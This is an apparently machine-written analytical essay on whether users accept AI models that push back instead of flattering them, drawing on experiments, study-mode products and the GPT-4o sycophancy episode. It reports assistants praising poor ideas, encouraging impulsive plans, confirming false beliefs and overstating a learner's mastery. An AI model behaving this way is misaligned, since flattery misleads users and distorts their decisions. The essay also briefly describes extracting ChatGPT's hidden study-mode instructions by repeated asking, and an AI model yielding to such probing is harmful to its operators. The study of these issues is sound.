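In the policy discussions, people rated the objective assistant lower than the default one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales and after statistical adjustment. Its average ratings were still about 3.7, above the middle of the scale. The two sycophantic assistants scored no better than the default, which already agreed with users often. On one set of survey questions, the default assistant gave the answer matching the user's stated view 72% of the time, while a neutral assistant would match about half the time.

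The paper's title refers to a gap between accuracy and approval, but no participant had to choose between the two. The accuracy figures come from factual questions put to the models without participants, while the ratings come from discussions of policies on which reasonable people disagree. Without pressure from a user, the four assistants were about equally accurate. Participants therefore saw the objective assistant disagree with them, but didn't see it get a fact right that another assistant would have got wrong.

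The email study was better suited to showing a benefit from pushback, but it found no clear one. People who used the objective assistant added more words than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality. The objective assistant's estimated advantage over the default was 0.03 points out of 5 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18), so a large benefit is unlikely on this task. An AI model graded the emails, and an assistant may not be able to improve a complaint about the wrong headphones very much.

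People were also more likely to lose confidence in their opinions after talking to the objective assistant than to the default one. That might be good if they were overconfident, but the policy questions had no right answers to check their confidence against. The overall difference among the four assistants fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

### Trust, intended reuse and choice

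People's trust in an assistant depends partly on whether it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, two of which had appeared in the preprint. In the experiment closest to real use, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

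People who got the endorsing AI rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted its competence and integrity more, by about 0.4 points each, and were 0.61 points more willing to return to it with similar questions. They were more convinced afterward that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often described the endorsing AI as objective or fair.

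In the added experiment, participants read the same replies, labeled as written by either a person or an AI. They trusted the replies less and rated the advice lower when the label was AI, but the endorsement swayed their judgment just as much, so thinking poorly of an assistant does little to protect a user from its flattery.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) also reports that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If the manager's assistant questions her plan to drop her supplier, she may conclude that it favours the supplier.

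Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, came closer to measuring whether people choose one assistant over another, rather than whether they say they would return to it. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants. One agreed with them, one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. Each person then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to.

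Most people (273, or 54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, far more than the 33% expected by chance. The test statistic in the paper implies that the other two assistants received 125 and 102 choices, but it doesn't show which received which. The assistant that challenged people therefore received either 20.4% or 25% of the choices.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to value its objectivity. So people weren't necessarily mistaking agreement for good advice, and some may have wanted company. The manager wants to make a good decision about a supplier, so these results, which concern personal situations, may overstate how strongly she would prefer agreement.

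Naveed and Fain found no gain in user approval from making an assistant more sycophantic than usual, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that users strongly preferred a sycophantic assistant to a neutral one. The results probably differ because the studies used different baselines. Naveed and Fain's default assistant was already agreeable, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model call to strip affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies. If so, users notice when ordinary agreeableness disappears, but extra flattery adds little. A company could then make an assistant somewhat less sycophantic than the worst current examples without losing approval, but it would lose some if it removed all affirmation.

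### After three weeks

Ratings from one short session might be a poor guide to lasting attitudes. Users could become less irritated as they get used to the pushback, or come to value an assistant whose objections had saved them from a mistake. They could also find that interruptions they tolerated at first become unbearable with repetition.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested part of this in a three-week study with 1,364 people. They randomly assigned participants to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the person was considering or had taken a possibly unwise action, so that easy approval could do harm.

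Throughout the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than those who used the challenging one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They were also more certain of their views and more inclined to follow the advice. Of these ratings, only feeling understood rose over time, and the paper reports that rise for the sycophantic and neutral groups.

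However, the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the challenging assistant and the other two. Across all three, about 16% of users failed to complete all 12 sessions. The researchers paid a bonus for finishing, so this shows only that people will tolerate being challenged when they are paid. They might still turn the setting off at home. Users of the challenging assistant felt less good straight after each conversation, but it did no detectable harm to their emotional well-being compared with the sycophantic assistant.

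Users rated the sycophantic assistant highly, but they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They also became more inclined to seek personal advice from the AI relative to friends and family. Intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong, did not differ between the two groups. Most of the paper's comparisons on these longer-term outcomes are with the neutral assistant, so they are better evidence about the effects of affirmation than about the benefits of being challenged.

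The study does not show whether people would come to value pushback if they could see that it helped. A person who took the challenging assistant's advice about a friendship would rarely find out within three weeks what would have happened otherwise. Students in Chile had an exam to pass, and those who received emails on using their assistant as a tutor rated it more useful than other students did. People may come to like pushback faster when they can soon see how it helped them. Three weeks is also too short to show whether users would eventually stop reading the objections.

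### Tone or disagreement

If people object mainly to a cold manner, designers could fix the problem by wording the same criticism more kindly. Naveed and Fain's results can't show whether manner is the main objection, because the objective assistant differed from the default in both manner and content. In tests on advice questions, it avoided direct disagreement in 54% of replies, compared with 81% for the default, and affirmed the user in 50%, compared with 78%. People may have rated it less respectful because it disagreed, because it disagreed more bluntly, or because it offered less comfort.

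Cheng and colleagues separated the effects of agreement and tone in an experiment with 804 people. Participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong, in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement affected how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, how they rated the answer's quality and whether they intended to return, while tone had no significant effect on any of the four.

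Tone did matter for one measure, trust in the AI's integrity. In the machine-like style, agreement raised this trust by 0.61 points on average. The warm style reduced that advantage by an estimated 0.57 points, nearly removing it, though the confidence interval is wide, running from almost zero to 1.14. The result still suggests that people might find a warm AI about as honest when it disagrees with them as when it agrees, even if they would rather return to one that agrees.

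A friendly tone can also backfire when the assistant gives way to the user. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) varied an assistant's tone and whether it moved towards the user's position. Doing so made complimentary assistants seem less authentic and trustworthy, but made neutral ones seem more so. Participants apparently saw the concession as insincere when it came with flattery and as open-minded when it didn't. Sycophancy may therefore be harder to recognise in a neutral assistant than in a complimentary one.

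Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed a sycophantic chatbot because it validated them, while its one-sided selection of facts made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. This suggests that an assistant could acknowledge the user's feelings and still give her the facts on both sides. The manager's assistant might say that three late deliveries would frustrate anyone, then ask how many orders arrived on time. This approach may have limited appeal, since a warm tone did not make disagreement as popular as agreement in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. But the disagreeing replies in that experiment told people that they had behaved badly, which is harder to accept than a question about deliveries.

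## What deployed products show

Users of a commercial product, unlike paid participants in an experiment, can turn pushback off or switch to another product, so their behaviour should be better evidence of how much pushback people will accept. But companies hold nearly all the records of that behaviour and decide which ones to publish.

### Three study modes

The clearest commercial examples are modes for students. Anthropic launched a learning mode for universities in April 2025. *Introducing Claude for Education* (Anthropic, 2025) describes Claude responding to a problem with questions such as "How would you approach this problem?" and "What evidence supports your conclusion?" That August, the company opened the mode to everyone as a "Learning" option in Claude's style menu, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Users can switch styles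 at any time during a conversation, according to an Anthropic help page.

OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It combines guiding questions, hints and quizzes, and adjusts them to the student's level. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that the mode uses the same underlying model with custom system instructions, text that the model reads before the user's message. *OpenAI* (Willison, 2025), a blog post on the launch, describes how the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to reveal these instructions by asking in a few different ways. OpenAI chose this method because it could revise the instructions quickly, and accepted that it would lead to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later, but in March 2026 it still described study mode as a set of instructions.

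Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August 2025. Heymans (2025) writes in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that better prompting "wasn't enough" to make a useful learning tool, so Google trained a family of models for teaching, called LearnLM, and then built their abilities into Gemini. Users still have to turn the feature on with a toggle in the prompt box (Engadget, *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students*). Teachers can also post a link that opens it directly. No published comparison shows whether training a model to teach works better than instructing it to.

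All three companies made pushback an option and left the ordinary assistant as the default, so a student who gets tired of the questions can switch modes and get the answer in seconds from much the same model. The option can also become harder to find. In May 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, noticed that study mode seemed to have gone from ChatGPT, according to Blockchain.News' *ChatGPT Study Mode removal sparks learning risks* (2026). Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the mode still worked if users typed "/study" or "/learn", though this helps only people who already know the commands. Anthropic seems to have left its mode alone, since its *Release notes* (2026) list no change to it between November 2025 and mid-November 2026.

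### A partial default for teenagers

OpenAI moved closer to pushback by default in August 2026. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of the chatbot that applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. In this version, study mode is on from the start only during "Study Hours", which teenagers or their parents can set. At other times, a "responsible homework reminder" appears when a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment, and redirects them to study mode.

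By default, the reminder appears when a teenager pastes in a worksheet but not when one asks for a quick fact. Its weakness is that teenagers may be able to get around it. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media asks how easily a frustrated teenager could get past the reminder in the same chat, change modes, or log out and ask again. OpenAI's announcement doesn't address this. Study Hours may work better because someone chooses it before the homework is due and the answer is tempting.

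### What the companies have measured

The three launch announcements described the products but gave no data on outcomes, though OpenAI's included praise from early student users. The first results came in OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), which describes a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used slightly different versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes.

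Students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics, a relative gain equivalent to raising an average of 60 marks to about 69. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI mentions technical problems that reduced study time. It also counted everyone offered study mode, including people who barely used it. This is a fair way to estimate the effect of a university offering such a tool, but it would hide some of the benefit to those who used it properly.

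Even the microeconomics result is weak evidence about pushback, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students with unrestricted AI also outscored students without it, so it is unclear whether study mode helped more than ordinary ChatGPT would have. OpenAI could have tested this by adding a group that used ordinary ChatGPT.

When OpenAI later launched the teen version, it wrote that its early evaluation had shown "promising gains in student performance", without mentioning that students showed no clear gain in one of the two subjects. OpenAI is now developing its own measures, which track things like persistence and motivation over months, and is testing them with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. The suspicion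 is reasonable, although the plan includes standard third-party tests and can use exam results from schools, and exams after a few weeks do miss a good deal.

Google has better outcome data, including the trial in *Teaching with Gemini*, but teachers ran the lessons in that trial. Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* also reports on a randomised study at a school in Lucknow, where students tried to develop their understanding, rather than just push for answers, in nearly three of every four conversations. These students were in a maths class with a teacher present, so the figure doesn't show what they would do alone at home, where they could switch to the ordinary mode with one click.

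There is even less data on usage. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers, which Reuters summarized in *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026). According to the summary, users with access to the teen version sent more messages about education and used tools such as study mode, but it doesn't say how many did so or how OpenAI made the comparison. If OpenAI compared autumn with summer, the start of the school year could explain the increase. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, but no published figure seems to show what share of them turn study mode on or how soon they turn it off.

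Another statistic in the report has a similar problem. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes, but many of those chats would have ended anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to withhold it from a random share of conversations and compare the two groups, which it could easily do.

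On the day OpenAI published its report, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, said that the teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. The dispute is about safety alerts, but it shows that an outside tester can judge a product less favourably than the company that makes it.

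### A writing teacher tries study mode

A college writing teacher tested ChatGPT's study mode for Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). Study mode did well on narrow questions with right answers. When the teacher deliberately wrote 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, it spotted the wrong exponent and went through the correction step by step. It was worse at judging what the learner knew. Its questions on photosynthesis were too easy for the high-school test the teacher had mentioned, and in some sessions it implied that the teacher had mastered material they plainly hadn't.

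Study mode performed worst on an argumentative essay about whether social media is good or bad for society. It said it would not write the essay. But when the teacher chose to argue that social media does harm, it didn't ask why. It supplied a list of harms to choose from, then a thesis sentence with three blanks to fill in. After the teacher submitted a rough opening paragraph, it gave a fair critique, then a polished version that a student could paste into the essay. The new version also dropped the teacher's promise to look at research and kept only the assertion that social media causes these harms.

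The teacher concluded that study mode was not much better than standard ChatGPT and would not recommend it to writing students. This is one person's experience with a product that changes often, and there was no formal comparison. Study mode withheld the answer when it was a number, but on a question of judgment, where pushback should matter most, it accepted the user's position and helped defend it. The manager with the late supplier would also be asking a question of judgment.

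### Too much flattery, then too little

Two episodes involving GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's standard model for a long time, come closest to natural experiments on agreeableness. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model conspicuously sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans. Users posted screenshots to mock it, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

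OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small group of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

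Users liked the flattering model in a short trial, but other users later complained about it loudly. These reactions are compatible, because someone who sees one warm answer may be pleased, while someone who sees a hundred screenshots notices that the model praises everybody. The complaints suggest a limit to how much flattery people will accept, which fits Naveed and Fain's finding that making an agreeable assistant more sycophantic did not increase approval. The complaints aren't evidence that people want to be challenged, because hardly anyone was asking for an assistant that would question their reasoning, and people who post screenshots are not a representative sample.

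In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. In OpenAI's own tests, which used conversations chosen to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. Many users objected that the new model felt cold, and some described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question".

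Some people were clearly attached to GPT-4o, but the protests can't show that they missed its agreeableness. GPT-5 also differed in style, response length and creative writing. OpenAI had removed the old models without warning, and a fault on launch day sent many questions to a weaker version of GPT-5. The protests also don't show how many people felt this way. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand because free users couldn't choose it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. A company considering a less agreeable assistant would remember the reaction, whatever its cause or size.

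### What conversation logs show

Logs of ordinary use include people who don't complain. *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, used a model to classify more than 300,000 Claude conversations that involved subjective judgment. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of these conversations, reframed them by adding another perspective in 6.6%, and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Strong resistance occurred mostly when people wanted something harmful or unethical. A separate Anthropic study from 2025 found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of conversations in which people sought emotional support or advice, usually for safety reasons.

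These rates are low, but they don't measure how often Claude should have objected. If most users were asking for reasonable things, 3% could be about right. A useful study would count how many of users' mistakes Claude questioned, which requires an independent way to identify those mistakes.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of how users rate an assistant that goes along with them. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a far-fetched theory or scripting a message to a partner word for word. Conversations with severe potential for distortion were rare, and the most common kind, those that could distort beliefs, made up about one in 1,300. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for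 distortion than to others. Ratings fell below the usual level when people seemed to have acted on the AI's value judgments or scripts, which they often regretted, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs.

Such ratings come only from people who choose to press the button, and conversations like these differ from others in many ways besides the lack of pushback. Still, the pattern matches the laboratory findings, and thumbs-up ratings are the kind of signal that OpenAI partly blamed for the failed update. Training on them will tend to reward agreement unless something else counteracts this.

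### Written rules and built-in critics

Written rules partly shape how deployed assistants respond to users' reasoning. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has included a rule against sycophancy since 2025. Under that rule, the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and a user who wants feedback should get a "firm sounding board" rather than automatic praise. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also rules out flattery. Claude should point out when a plan seems mistaken and then respect the person's decision.

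Neither document requires pushback by default in the full sense. Under both, a model should point out a problem it notices, but it need not ask for the user's reasons first, offer a rival answer or hold anything back. Anthropic's document notes that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. A model that follows these rules should mention a visible flaw in the manager's message, but it would have none to mention if she had merely left out the deliveries that arrived on time. The rules also don't guarantee the behaviour, since nearly all the models in Parikh's survey still agreed more when the user stated a preference first.

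Some products now include a critic, such as Critique, which Microsoft added in March 2026 to Researcher, the report-writing tool in its office assistant. If the user leaves the choice of model on automatic, one model drafts the report and a second reviews it before the user sees it. This should catch some of the AI's errors without annoying the user, because the review happens out of sight. For the same reason, it doesn't test the user's own reasoning. If a manager asked for a report on how to replace her supplier, the second model could improve the plan without anyone asking whether she should replace the supplier at all.

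### Who gains from agreement

Companies have a commercial reason to leave things this way. They can quickly see when pushback leads to lower ratings, shorter sessions or cancelled subscriptions, but they have no record of the mistakes it prevents. Users can switch assistants in a minute, and most people in the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the assistant that agreed with them. If only one company makes its assistant more demanding, it risks losing users to its rivals, even if every company would be content with a stricter standard that applied to all.

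The incentive to please the user is weaker when someone else is paying. Universities buy access for whole campuses, as in Anthropic's agreement with Northeastern University, which covers 50,000 students, faculty and staff. They care more about exams and cheating than about whether students find the assistant agreeable. OpenAI's head of education, Leah Belsky, has said that "learning requires friction" (Langreo, 2025, *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT's New Study Mode Feature*). That is easier to say to teachers than to a subscriber who wants an email written. Employers could similarly want an assistant that improves their managers' decisions, but AI companies have mostly aimed their questioning modes at students.

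Lawsuits now give companies a reason to build assistants that challenge users. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Common rules would also protect a stricter assistant from a more permissive competitor. The allegations against OpenAI have not yet been proven, but the sums at stake could be large. Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed its social networks to addict children, according to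 Geo News.

Legal pressure of this kind is aimed at the worst outcomes, and companies will probably respond by trying to prevent those. The teen version of ChatGPT already has rules against romantic language and encouraging emotional dependence. A court may well ask why a chatbot agreed that a user's neighbours were spying on him, but probably not why one agreed that three late deliveries justified dropping a supplier. That leaves the commercial incentive to agree with users mostly unopposed in everyday decisions.
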